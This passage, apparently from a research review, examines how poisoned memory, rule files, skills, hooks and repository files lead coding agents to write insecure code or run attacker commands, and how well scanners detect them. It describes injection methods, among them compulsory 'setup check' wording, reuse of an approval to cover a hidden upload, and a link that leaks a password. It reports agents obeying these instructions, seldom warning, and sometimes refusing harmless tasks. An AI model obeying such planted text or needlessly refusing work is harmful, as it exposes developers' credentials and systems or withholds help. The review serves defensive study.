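Chen, Cheng and colleagues also tested a general reminder to write secure code, on tasks where the stored preference had made the code vulnerable. Adding the reminder to the request lowered ChatGPT's vulnerability rate by 24.4 percentage points, but the share of code that worked fell by 15.9 points. In one example where the reminder was stored rather than added to the request, ChatGPT wrote a check so strict that it rejected valid input.

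Coding agents keep similar notes of their own. Cisco showed that an attacker could poison Claude Code's memory so that the agent gave a developer insecure guidance. Anthropic then changed the relevant part of the system prompt in version 2.1.50.

### How specific the guidance has to be

The preferences that had a clear effect named a technique, while the malicious rule files mostly promoted a general attitude to checks. Guo and colleagues found that this difference matters greatly for advice meant to help. They gave six kinds of security guidance to Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, all running the same Qwen3.6 model, and measured how often the code worked but was vulnerable. Each agent attempted every task five times under each condition.

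| Guidance added to the request | Runs with working but vulnerable code |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| One-line security reminder | 25.3% |
| All 218 principles from a published guide | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant principles | 23.3% |
| Relevant principle restated for this class of code | 16.7% |
| Guidance written for this task | 6.9% |
| Description of the known fix | 8.1% |

The first three kinds of guidance made no measurable difference, even though the published principles directly covered the weakness in 19 of the 27 tasks. Restating the principle for the class of code being written lowered the rate by 10.8 points. The agents seem to have had the knowledge but needed help seeing where it applied.

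Harmful guidance may work the same way, though nobody has run the equivalent experiment. The effects may not be equal, because training should make models less likely to follow bad advice than good advice. The comparison still helps to interpret the rule-file experiment, whose files each addressed one weakness class but no particular task. If those files had done as much harm as the class-specific principle did good, about four of 36 tasks would have become insecure, too few for the sign test to detect.

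Guo and colleagues also show that text in an instruction file can make code more secure. They had agents fix a vulnerability and then write what they had learned into their instruction file. In a new session on a variant of the same problem, these agents wrote vulnerable code 13.9% of the time, compared with 36.7% for agents that had never seen the vulnerability. On a different problem with the same type of weakness, the notes made no clear difference. Nearly half of them referred to functions or fields in the original task, which may explain why they didn't transfer.

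### Vulnerabilities copied from existing code

The code already in a repository also influences how an agent writes new code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) measured the effect on security by giving agents the same task and changing only the surrounding code.

In a more controlled test, agents had to build a new web service in a folder that already held other, unrelated services. Each agent attempted 96 such tasks three times each. Compared with an empty folder, the share of results that were both correct and secure fell by 3.4 percentage points on average when the existing services contained weaknesses that could also occur in the new one, and rose by 4.4 points when the existing services were secure. Weaknesses that couldn't occur in the new service made little difference.

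The other test used 20 tasks from five real C and C++ projects. The agent had to complete a function, and similar code elsewhere in the project either included or omitted the necessary safeguard, such as a bounds check. Each agent attempted each version five times. When the similar code was insecure, the share of secure results was 35.4 percentage points lower on average. The drop ranged from 25 to 49 points across five models and was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose share fell from 91% to 42%.

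The 3.4-point average compares insecure neighbours with no neighbours, while the 35.4-point average compares insecure code with secure code. In the web-service test, the gap between insecure and secure code was 7.8 points. The remaining difference is probably because an agent completing a function has to read the code around it. The C and C++ test also checked only whether the project still compiled and whether one known attack succeeded, not whether the new code did everything it should.

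This is stronger evidence than Santos de Moura and colleagues' experiment because Sun and colleagues used repeated runs and a secure version of the same project. But it concerns code rather than instructions. Sun and colleagues didn't study attackers who plant vulnerable examples on purpose, though they note that such an attack would exploit the same mechanism. A skill can include example code, so a malicious skill might work this way too, but they didn't test that.

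When the researchers asked agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the weakness in 69.9% of cases. Asked instead why they had written the code that way, they cited similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of answers. An explanation given afterwards may not be the real cause, but this one agrees with what happened when the researchers changed that similar code. Agents rarely warned of the weakness unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8% of its final messages about vulnerable code and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three models never did.

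When Sun and colleagues added a sentence asking the agent to follow the repository's structure and code style, the gap in the C and C++ projects grew to between 39 and 55 points. Many ordinary rule files already contain similar advice. Sun and colleagues put the sentence in the request, and it might have less influence in a long rule file. But if the effect carries over, a well-meant rule about consistency could make new code less secure wherever the existing code has vulnerabilities. Asking agents to be careful or to follow security best practices narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

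A malicious rule and existing code can also reinforce each other. *Bad Memory* gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a second programming task after a first one under the rule about printing a private key. The model added the harmful code in six of ten first sessions and in all ten later ones. The paper attributes the increase to the file from the first session, which it says made the harmful code look like an established part of the project. The rule was still in place, so the test doesn't show whether the model would have kept adding the code without it.

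## Instructions that make the agent run commands while it works

A command takes effect while the developer is still waiting for the agent's answer, whereas a weakness in finished code does no harm until someone exploits it. Researchers have tested agents with malicious setup steps in thousands of runs, but they have not always measured the same thing. One of the highest published attack success rates counts agents that only said they would run the command.

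### From a line of text to a command

Suppose a developer downloads a rule file and asks the agent to refactor a project (reorganise its code without changing what it does). Alongside style advice, the file includes a debugging step that the agent must do first. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* that the agent may read this step as part of the project's context and treat it as a legitimate requirement. If it does, it sends a command to the harness, which runs it with the developer's permissions, so the command can open anything the developer can, including private keys and other projects.

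An agent can run an attacker's commands while working as intended. Real projects need setup steps, and a useful agent carries them out without further prompting. The model has to rely on text the attacker wrote to judge whether a step belongs to the task.

The rule file doesn't have to contain the command. In an earlier experiment by the same group, reported in *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the rules mostly described the desired result in neutral words, and the agent worked out how to achieve it. In one run, Cursor's agent searched the whole disk for cloud credentials, then narrowed the search to the users' home folders. A reviewer therefore has to consider what each rule would lead the agent to do, as well as check for dangerous commands.

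### Commands that don't depend on persuading the model

A hook runs without the model deciding whether to follow it, so a malicious hook works equally well however cautious the model is. Experiments that measure how often a model obeys an instruction therefore don't measure this risk.

A flaw in the harness can have the same effect. Liu and colleagues' 2026 article describes one in Claude Code, listed as CVE-2025-65099 in the public catalogue of security flaws. A malicious project settings file could run code before the developer saw the prompt about whether to trust the project. The developer didn't have to type a request or turn on automatic approval. Vendors can fix flaws like this one, but hooks are designed to run without a decision by the model.

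An agent decides whether to run a bundled script based on the script's advertised purpose, normally without seeing the code, so it may not know what else the script does. *AgentTrap*, a benchmark by Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026), includes helper scripts that do the advertised job but also read secrets, change settings or send data elsewhere.

### How one approval covered a different action

The demonstration by Schmotz and colleagues, in which a presentation skill secretly uploaded the file, also shows how a developer can lose the protection of approval prompts. Editing the slides required Python commands, and Claude Code asked before running them. The researchers chose the option to allow the action and not ask again. The upload script also ran in Python, so the same approval covered it, and Claude Code sent the slides to a stranger without asking.

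In Claude's web version, the upload failed because the system allowed outgoing connections only to package managers. The researchers then altered the skill so that Claude's answer contained a link that included a password from the last slide. If the user had clicked the link, it would have sent the password to the attacker despite the network restriction.

This small demonstration from October 2025 used one edited skill and didn't measure a success rate. It assumed that the developer didn't check the skill's scripts and chose the broader permission. It doesn't show how often developers do either, or whether current versions of Claude Code handle approvals the same way.

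### Poisoned rule files in Cursor and Copilot

In 2025, Liu and colleagues ran an early large test of whether rule files could make agents execute commands. They took five rule files from a popular public collection and paired each with a matching open-source project. For each test, they added one of 314 malicious instructions to the rule file and asked the agent to refactor the project according to the rules. The instructions were based on Atomic Red Team, a library of commands that security teams use to test their defences.

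The researchers ran each test once, let the agents run every command without approval, and stopped each test after 180 seconds. They counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a command that at least partly matched the intended one. Two researchers checked 339 results by hand and found that the automatic scoring was right in 99.1% of cases and that 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole intended action.

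Cursor's automatic mode, which picks the model itself, had success rates of 66.9% to 84.1% across the five projects. The comparison of agents and models used only the TypeScript project:

| Agent and model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 83.4% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% or 73.9% (the paper gives both) |
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot, Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% |
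| GitHub Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Both named models followed the malicious instructions less often in Copilot than in Cursor, so the harness made a difference. A failed attack didn't necessarily mean that the agent had noticed it. In 44.9% of tests with Gemini in Copilot, the agent ran only ordinary development commands.

Malicious instructions succeeded far more often when their wording made the step compulsory. In a smaller test of 20 instructions, 15 succeeded in their original form, but at most one did after the researchers removed that wording. A command that a rule file makes compulsory without explanation is therefore worth checking, although legitimate rule files also contain compulsory steps.

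Blocking the terminal didn't remove the danger. In another test of all 314 instructions, the researchers tried to get the agent to put the harmful command into the project's source code, where it could run later when the developer started the program. The resulting file contained the command in 88.2% of cases. This figure measures how often the agent wrote the harmful code, not how often an attack was completed.

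### Skill files that present a command as a required setup check

*Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, August 2026) reported a much larger test with skills. The researchers took 471 Linux commands from Atomic Red Team and had six language models each write an innocent-sounding description of every command, which produced 2,826 skill files. Every file presented its command as a setup check that the agent had to complete before starting work.

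The tests used Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen Code with Qwen3-Coder-Plus, both with automatic approval and a 120-second limit. Each agent was asked to build a simple web app, and also to read the repository's files, learn which skills were available and carry out the necessary steps without asking. These instructions gave the agent a direct reason to open the malicious file, whereas an installed skill normally has to match the task before the agent opens it.

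Yang and colleagues report an "exploitability rate", the share of completed runs in which the agent either said it would run the command or confirmed having run it. The rate was 95.5–96.1% for Gemini CLI and 71.6–74.0% for Qwen Code. The lower figure in each range counts runs that a majority of three language models identified from the records. The higher figure adds runs that the majority missed, though the agent had clearly committed to running the command.

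The researchers found evidence that the agent had executed the command in only one of 5,629 runs. They blame the time limit and the restricted test environment, which they say typically stopped the agent after it had announced that it would run the command. That may be right, but they also justify the 120-second limit by saying it gave agents enough time to start the command or decline it. The experiment can't show how often agents that announced the command would have gone on to execute it.

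The figure for Qwen Code also depends heavily on which model judges the records. One judge model classed 94.8% of Qwen Code's runs as successful attacks and another only 22.4%, because Qwen Code often mentioned the setup check and then moved on without clearly accepting it. One researcher labelled a sample by hand without seeing the verdicts, and the resulting estimates were 95.5% for Gemini CLI and 70.9% for Qwen Code. These estimates support the majority verdicts, though only one person did the labelling.

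The agents called the command unsafe and declined it in only 112 runs, or 1.99% of the total. In another 74 runs, Qwen Code skipped the check as irrelevant to building a web app. Gemini CLI never did this. The two agents differed most on commands for sending data out of the machine, with Gemini CLI agreeing to 95.5% of these and Qwen Code to 38.5%. The results varied little with which model had written the skill's description, so an attacker wouldn't need an especially capable model.

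### What agents did with malicious skills at runtime

*AgentTrap*, published in May 2026, looks for effects as well as declarations. It has 91 tasks with a malicious skill and 50 with harmless ones. Ten of the malicious skills came from ClawHub, and the researchers made the other 81 by altering popular harmless skills. In every task, the user makes an ordinary request, such as to summarize a document or test a web application.

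For each malicious task, Zhuang and colleagues defined in advance what counted as a successful attack, such as a changed setting or data arriving at a simulated outside server. They counted a run as blocked only if the agent reached the malicious step and then refused, stopped or contained it. They put runs in which the attack was never triggered or left no evidence in a separate category, so an agent got no credit for missing the malicious step by luck.

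They ran some models twice, once with only a minimal set of tools and once inside a full coding agent. These are the results for the 91 malicious tasks:

| Model | Setting | Attack succeeded | Blocked | Not triggered or no evidence | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Minimal tools | 43 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex | 64 | 2 | 25 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Minimal tools | 55 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
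| GPT-5.3 Codex | Codex | 54 | 2 | 31 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku | Minimal tools | 27 | 1 | 7 | 56 |
| Claude Haiku | Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Minimal tools | 17 | 30 | 42 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Minimal tools | 58 | 1 | 32 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | Minimal tools | 73 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Minimal tools | 75 | 5 | 10 | 1 |

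Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked far more attacks than any other model. It blocked 30 with minimal tools and 56 in Claude Code, but the number of successful attacks also rose, from 17 to 33, probably because the full agent got further into the skills' instructions and met more of the malicious steps. Of the attacks that were either blocked or successful, 36% succeeded with minimal tools and 37% in Claude Code. The extra blocks therefore don't show that Claude Code made the model better at resisting the attacks it reached.

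With minimal tools, 56 of Claude Haiku's runs were inconclusive, so its 27 successes don't show that it was safer in that setting. The researchers also ran two models in OpenClaw, but they consider those results too unstable to interpret, so the table leaves them out.

Attacks succeeded most often when the harmful step resembled routine work, such as changing a configuration or connecting a service. Agents were better at spotting hidden content and openly suspicious instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with minimal tools was needlessly defensive on five of the 50 harmless tasks, and the other combinations in the table had no such cases.

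The researchers also gave Claude Code a CLAUDE.md file and stored notes typical of a developer who works alone. Blocked attacks fell from 56 to 52, which the researchers present as evidence that a user's own instructions change the agent's security. However, successful attacks also fell, from 33 to 31. Differences this small could easily come from variation between runs.

*AgentTrap* replaced the part of each product that runs commands with its own controlled version. The results for Codex and Claude Code therefore show how the models behaved inside those agents, but not how well the products' own permission prompts and restrictions would protect a developer.

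### How the task and the developer's wording change the risk

Developers also influence the outcome through what they ask for and which instructions they supply. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, measured this in 20 open-source repositories that they had poisoned. They put the malicious code in a configuration or test file rather than in a bundle. The skills and rules belonged to the developer and were harmless or protective.

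The main test ran Codex with GPT-5.4 on 1,920 combinations of repository, task, wording, instructions and type of poisoning, with no approvals required. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the researchers' own server received a planted secret, a stricter standard than a declared intention. The alert rate is the share in which the agent explicitly identified the danger, warned about it or refused.

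| Task | Attack success rate | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and start the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

Running the tests was the most dangerous request, and the agent seldom warned about it. Even when the agent had read the poisoned file, the attack succeeded in 51.3% of test runs and 26.4% of installations in cases without added skills. The researchers suggest that an agent inspects a configuration file before using it, but treats a test file as code it has been told to run. As with a bundled script, the attack could succeed without the agent accepting a suspicious instruction.

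The developer's wording mattered much less than the task. The researchers collected requests from social media, grouped them by style and rewrote the tasks in three of the styles. The attack succeeded in 25.8% of runs with the standard wording, 21.1% with chatty and vague requests, 20.5% with very terse ones, and 26.5% with requests full of typos. Only the terse style differed significantly from the standard wording, but the evidence is weak because the result was barely significant (*p* = 0.036) and the researchers compared three styles.

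Zhu and colleagues also give two incompatible explanations for the effect of terse requests. In their main results, they suggest that the agent explores the project more thoroughly and comes across the poisoned files. But in a project they examined more closely, the agent took only 37 actions after a terse request, compared with 52 after the standard one, and stopped before reaching the malicious test. Alerts didn't become more common, which also suggests that the agent did less. Developers therefore have little reason to write terse requests for the sake of security.

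Liu and colleagues had also found that the developer's wording made little difference. They tested 20 malicious instructions with each of five requests, and between 15 and 19 succeeded each time. When the request was for a different task, rewriting the README, 18 succeeded. The type of task probably mattered more in Zhu and colleagues' study because a poisoned test does harm only when something runs it, whereas a rule file can steer the agent during any task.

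### Whether security rules help

Zhu and colleagues compared agents given no instructions, ordinary skills collected from GitHub, or the same kind of skills with added security rules. The rules prohibited actions such as running unverified code, or required the agent to ask before contacting a server. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the alert rate.

| Agent and model | No skills or rules | Ordinary skills | Skills and security rules |
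|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 22.6% / 10.5% | 25.5% / 10.1% | 22.3% / 14.8% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 23.0% / 12.8% | 18.1% / 12.5%* | 16.3% / 12.5%* |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 7.7% / 6.0% | 4.7% / 0.0%* | 3.3% / 0.0%* |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.6% / 8.5% | 9.0% / 0.0%* | 4.0% / 0.0%* |

The results with an asterisk come from a smaller set of tasks, so they aren't comparable with those in the first column. The paper doesn't explain the zeros, which are odd because the same agents raised alerts in the full runs.

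In the complete results for Codex with GPT-5.4, security rules led to more warnings but no clear fall in successful attacks. Zhu and colleagues say the warning often came during or after the harmful action. A developer who reads such a warning knows to replace the stolen credentials, but the warning doesn't prevent the theft.

The results differed between tasks, which the overall average doesn't show. When the agent had to install and start the project, the attack success rate fell from about 30% without skills or rules to 19% with both. When it had to fix a bug, the rate rose from about 4% to 12%, and most of that rise appeared with ordinary skills alone. Each figure comes from roughly 160 runs, and the researchers didn't set out to test this pattern. Still, the pattern suggests that security rules may help most when the agent is already examining the relevant file.

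### Why the rates can't be ranked

The 96% figure for Gemini CLI and the 6.6% figure for Claude Code come from different experiments that counted different events, so they don't show which agent is more dangerous.

| Study | Location of the malicious material | What counted as success | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Rule file | The agent ran at least part of the intended command | Automatic approval |
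| Yang and colleagues | Skill file in the repository | The agent said it would run the command, or confirmed that it had | Automatic approval |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Installed skill | An effect specified in advance for each task | The benchmark's own controls |
| Zhu and colleagues | Configuration or test file | The planted secret reached the researchers' server | Automatic approval |

Yang and colleagues found only one confirmed command. Counting only confirmed commands would have given a rate close to zero, which would have been just as misleading as their reported rate, but too low instead of too high. The malicious commands also differ in how much damage they do. Some of those from Atomic Red Team only list information about the computer, which does little damage unless the attacker also receives the result. Others create user accounts or change who can log in.

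As in the package experiments, automatic approval probably raises the rates by an unknown amount. The difference may be small for a developer who grants broad permissions, because the agent can apply a remembered approval to later commands, as in Schmotz and colleagues' demonstration.

Comparisons within one study are more reliable, as long as the runs used the same tasks. For instance, with GPT-5.4 and no added skills, the attack in the poisoned repositories succeeded in 22.6% of runs in Codex and 7.7% in OpenCode. Copilot and Cursor also differed when they used the same model. A success rate for a model alone therefore leaves out much of what determines the risk.

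Many of the models have also been replaced. The 2025 experiment used Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now several generations old. Newer versions have also replaced GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. None of these experiments covers GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Antigravity, Google's replacement for Gemini CLI.

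## Detecting a malicious bundle before it is used

Stopping a malicious bundle before an agent loads it would prevent all three effects, whichever model and harness the developer uses. Most detectors use static analysis, which reads the bundle's files without running them. Others run the bundle in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do, and record what happens. Studies often report a detector's recall, the share of malicious bundles it flags, which is 100% minus the false negative rate.

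### Checks for hidden characters

The simplest check scans a file for characters that display nothing on the screen and warns if it finds any. GitHub's warning about hidden Unicode text, which followed the Rules File Backdoor demonstration, works this way. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an install-time filter that includes a rule for clusters of zero-width characters.

A long run of invisible characters in an English rule file is a good reason to reject the file, but a single one is only weak evidence that the file is malicious, because some emoji and some writing systems, such as Persian, need them.

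The check would have found nothing in the package experiments by Wang and colleagues, because the attacker's text consisted of readable sentences.

Hiding an instruction also seems to make it less effective. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) generated skills with malicious instructions and tried them on a coding agent. They kept a skill only if the agent either followed the instruction or recognised and refused it. They kept 62.5% of the skills with hidden instructions, compared with 89.7% of those whose whole stated purpose was a disguise. The 62.5% covers instructions hidden with HTML comments and look-alike letters as well as invisible characters.

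### Pattern rules

A pattern scanner searches a bundle's files for text that often appears in attacks, such as the path to a credentials file or a command that downloads and runs a program. It lists the matches, usually with a severity for each. These scanners are fast, and a reviewer can see which line caused an alert.

Legitimate developer tools also download programs and use credentials. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui et al., 2026) tested two general-purpose pattern scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. One of them, YARA, a common tool for recognising malware, produced an average of 106 alerts per harmless skill and 60 per malicious one. The medians were almost equal, so a few harmless skills with hundreds of alerts probably account for the difference in averages.

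The researchers used a separate set of skills to choose how many alerts counted as a detection. With that threshold, YARA flagged 91% of the malicious skills but also 82% of the harmless ones. Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor flagged 33% and 28%, respectively, so it barely distinguished malicious skills from harmless ones.

Pattern rules also miss attacks written in ordinary language. Guo and colleagues tested the pattern-only mode of a skill scanner from the software company Sentry on generated skills that each contained an attack one to three sentences long. The scanner caught 5.1% of these skills.

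### Program analysis across text and scripts

A more thorough scanner examines how the parts of a bundle work together. Reading a password, encoding data and contacting a website are all common operations, but a script that reads a password, encodes it and sends the result to a website is much more suspicious. Program analysis looks for complete sequences like this one, and can also compare the code with the skill's description in SKILL.md.

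The SkillsMetric scanner by Chen and colleagues combines five measurements into a score from 0 to 100:

```
score = 0.15 × dangerous patterns
      + 0.20 × unusual byte statistics
      + 0.30 × data flow from a sensitive source to an outside destination
      + 0.15 × unusual combinations of imported packages
      + 0.10 × mismatch between description and code
      + bonus
```

Unusual byte statistics can reveal encoded or encrypted content. The bonus is 5 points if two of the other four measurements find something, and 10 if three or more do. Data flow has the largest weight because complete chains are rare in harmless code. A score of 25 or more counts as a detection.

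Chen and colleagues tested the scanner on 2,000 skills they treated as harmless and 266 malicious ones they had made themselves. It caught 62% of the malicious skills, including 93% of those that sent data out, 42% of the prompt injections and 28% of those that ran a remote script. It missed all 11 skills that destroyed files, because a command that deletes someone's project looks just like one that clears up temporary files. Several of these groups are small, and only 12 skills were prompt injections.

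The number of false alarms is less clear. The paper reports a precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of 63.4% from a single run and 89.4% from repeated tests on different parts of the data. These values imply false positive rates of about 5% and 1%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

They also scored the SKILL.md files of 138,133 public skills, without their scripts, and inspected the highest-scoring files by hand. Most belonged to legitimate security tools, such as virus scanners, which have to mention dangerous commands. A high score therefore shows that a skill deals with security-sensitive operations, but not that its author means harm.

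### Classifiers and language models as judges

Other detectors evaluate the text as a whole. One kind is a classifier, a model trained on examples of prompt injections and harmless text to output the probability that a new text is an injection. Another is a general language model used as a judge, prompted to decide whether the text contains an attack. The judge can take an instruction's purpose into account, but it costs more to run, and the attacker's text might influence its verdict.

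Wang and colleagues tested five such detectors on 200 rule files. They collected 100 harmless files from public repositories and made a malicious copy of each by adding text at the top that steered the agent to an attacker's package.

| Detector | How it decides | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-DeBERTa | Classifier trained on prompt injections | 100% | 3% |
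| PromptGuard | Small classifier from Meta | 46% | 5% |
| DataSentinel | Asks a model to repeat a secret key while it reads the file; failure counts as an attack | 49% | 16% |
| PromptArmor | Asks GPT-5 whether the file contains an injection | 20% | 34% |
| PIShield | Examines the internal state of a Llama model as it reads the file | 21% | 11% |

None of the detectors is accurate enough to be the only check before a file is installed. ProtectAI-DeBERTa flagged three of the harmless files but none of the malicious copies, not even the copies of those three files. PromptArmor missed the fewest attacks but would have blocked a third of the harmless files.

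Ordinary rule files look like injections because, like skills, they consist of instructions to the model, often worded as requirements. Wang and colleagues attribute PromptArmor's false alarms to this resemblance. It may also explain DataSentinel's false alarms, since harmless instructions could distract its detection model from repeating the key.

PromptArmor may also be worse at recognising attacks than its 20% false negative rate suggests. Each malicious file contained the full text of a harmless one. If ordinary rules led PromptArmor to flag 34 of the harmless files, the same rules could have made it flag their malicious copies, whether or not it detected the attack. The paper doesn't report which sentences led to each verdict.

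The test used only one kind of attack, always at the top of the file, so the results don't show how well these detectors would recognise other attacks, such as a rule that discourages security checks.

### How many alarms would be correct

The malicious half of that test set makes the detectors look more useful than they would be in practice, where most files are harmless. Suppose a company scans 10,000 rule files, of which 1% are malicious, with a detector that has PIShield's error rates:

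```
malicious files:  100      caught:        79% of 100   = 79
harmless files:   9,900    wrongly flagged: 11% of 9,900 = 1,089

correct alarms = 79 / (79 + 1,089) = 6.8%
```

About 7% of the alarms are correct. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, the company needs about 97 hours to find 79 malicious files, and another 21 go undetected.

The detector has some value, because a file that passes is less likely to be malicious than an unscanned one. Of the 8,832 unflagged files, 21 are malicious, or 0.24%, compared with 1% of all the files scanned. But for half of the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 11% to about 0.8%.

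The share of files that are malicious matters as much as the detector. Nobody has a reliable figure for rule files, but estimates for skills vary widely enough to show the effect. This table applies the same detector to three shares, the first from the two-registry count and the last from Koi's first audit of ClawHub.

| Malicious share | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged | Correct alarms |
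|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 13 of 16 | 1,098 | 1% |
| 1% | 79 of 100 | 1,089 | 7% |
| 11.9% | 940 of 1,190 | 969 | 49% |

The same scanner could therefore be useful on a marketplace under attack but mostly a nuisance in a company's own collection. The error rates are also uncertain. Because the test included only 100 harmless files, PIShield's actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 19%. In the example where 1% of files are malicious, about 12% of alarms would be correct at the lower rate and about 4% at the higher rate.

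### Skill scanners on a large benchmark

Guo and colleagues compared 12 configurations of skill scanners on a much larger set. Of its 3,944 malicious skills, they had generated 3,214 and checked in a sandbox that each one worked. Another 703 came from real attacks and 27 from the test suites of existing scanners. The 4,000 harmless skills were among the most downloaded on ClawHub. These are six of the results, with the false positive rate calculated from the number of harmless skills flagged:

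| Scanner | Method | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | Rules and language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with language model | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, static only | Rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |

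The scanners that use a language model caught far more attacks but also flagged many popular, harmless skills. The scanners without one raised fewer false alarms mainly because they flagged fewer skills overall.

Sentry's full mode caught 97.6% of prompt injections, so the detailed results don't support the claim in the paper's summary that the strongest scanner "collapses" on them. The claim better fits the other two scanners that use a language model. AI-Infra-Guard's recall fell from 99.2% on attacks in code to 74.8% on attacks in instructions. It caught 35.8% of skills that insert biased or false content into the agent's output, and Cisco's scanner caught 32.1%.

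That last category is the closest the benchmark comes to covering changes in the code an agent writes. Neither this benchmark nor SkillsMetric has a category for instructions that make code less secure. The scanners earned their high scores mostly by detecting attacks such as data theft and malware, so those scores can't be applied to instructions that affect code in subtler ways.

### How the choice of sample changes the scores

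When Guo and colleagues counted only the 703 real malicious skills, the scanners' ranking changed. VirusTotal's recall rose from 21.6% to 87.9% and Snyk's from 28.7% to 77.2%, while AI-Infra-Guard's fell from 86.6% to 74.0%.

The real skills had little variety. Two accounts published 81% of them, and 86.6% worked by getting the agent or user to install malware. VirusTotal detected 99.3% of these but only 9.1% of the skills that stole credentials. Its high score therefore depends on the methods a few attackers happened to use.

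The real skills may also have been unusually easy for VirusTotal to detect, because the researchers found them through public reports of attacks and antivirus companies could already have seen the files. ClawHub uses VirusTotal to screen skills, which may help explain why the service flagged only four of the site's popular ones. Neither result shows how quickly VirusTotal would detect a new campaign.

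Generated skills cover many kinds of attack evenly, but one automated system wrote them all, and real attackers favor some kinds over others. Developers need results from real malicious skills to judge protection against current campaigns, and from generated ones to see what a scanner would miss if attackers changed their methods.

Two tests of Cisco's scanner show how much the rest of the set-up matters. In *Malicious SkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it on skills from collections they had set aside. They gave it only each skill's main instruction text and counted only high or critical alerts. Truong-Le and colleagues gave it complete skills and counted alerts of any severity.

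| Study | Cisco's configuration | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Default; any alert counts | 91% | 55% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | With the small model Qwen3:8B | 85% | 67% |
| Guo and colleagues | Static only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | With GPT-5.4-mini | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Static; high or critical alerts only | 2.5% | 1.1% |

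A buyer who saw only one of these rows could conclude that the scanner catches nearly everything or almost nothing. The studies used different samples, files, thresholds and sometimes models, so they don't show how much each affected the results.

The sample alone probably doesn't explain the difference between 91% and 35.6%. Half of the malicious skills that Truong-Le and colleagues collected came from *MalSkillBench*. If the same was true of their test set, catching 35.6% of that half and all of the other half would give only 68% overall. Counting any alert as a detection probably accounts for much of the rest.

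In Truong-Le and colleagues' test, Cisco's scanner caught five fewer malicious skills and flagged seven more harmless ones with a language model than without one. However, the model was small, and the researchers used the scanner's own final verdict instead of counting alerts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the model's effect.

Detectors trained on examples can also mistake a collection's style for a sign of malice. Wang, Liu and colleagues combined 13 public sources, including *MalSkillBench*, and removed duplicates, which left 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills. They then trained simple classifiers on the words in each skill.

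When the training and test skills came from the same sources, the best classifier flagged 9.4% of the harmless skills. On sources it hadn't seen in training, it flagged 62.4% of the harmless skills and still caught 95.6% of the malicious ones. One source supplied 293 of the 340 false alarms, but the classifier also flagged more than half of the harmless skills from the other sources. A classifier that performs well in its developer's own test may therefore flag most harmless skills written in an unfamiliar style.

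The prompt-injection detectors were just as inconsistent when Guo and colleagues ran them on skills, with each skill's instructions and scripts joined into one text. DataSentinel flagged 16% of the harmless rule files but 99.5% of the harmless skills (3,979 of 4,000). PromptGuard's recall was 54% on the rule files but 26.2% on the skills, and its false positive rate rose from 5% to 31.4%. These detectors need to be tested on the kind of file they will screen.

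### Trial runs in a sandbox

Sandbox testing examines what the agent does after loading a bundle, rather than what the bundle's text looks like. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillDetonate, a system that runs an agent with the skill and follows sensitive data from its source to wherever it ends up.

The sandbox presents files to the agent through a virtual file system. When the agent or a script reads a sensitive file, the system adds a marker to the data. If the marker later appears in the agent's context, the model has received the data, and the system can track the data into the commands the model issues next.

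A script that compresses or encrypts the data destroys the markers, so SkillDetonate also records system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to open files, start other programs or use the network. It uses these records to identify which program read the sensitive file, what that program wrote, and whether another program sent the result elsewhere.

Some skills produce further instructions only when they run. SkillDetonate captures these and returns them to the agent's session, so the agent carries them out under observation. Otherwise the test might end before the harmful step.

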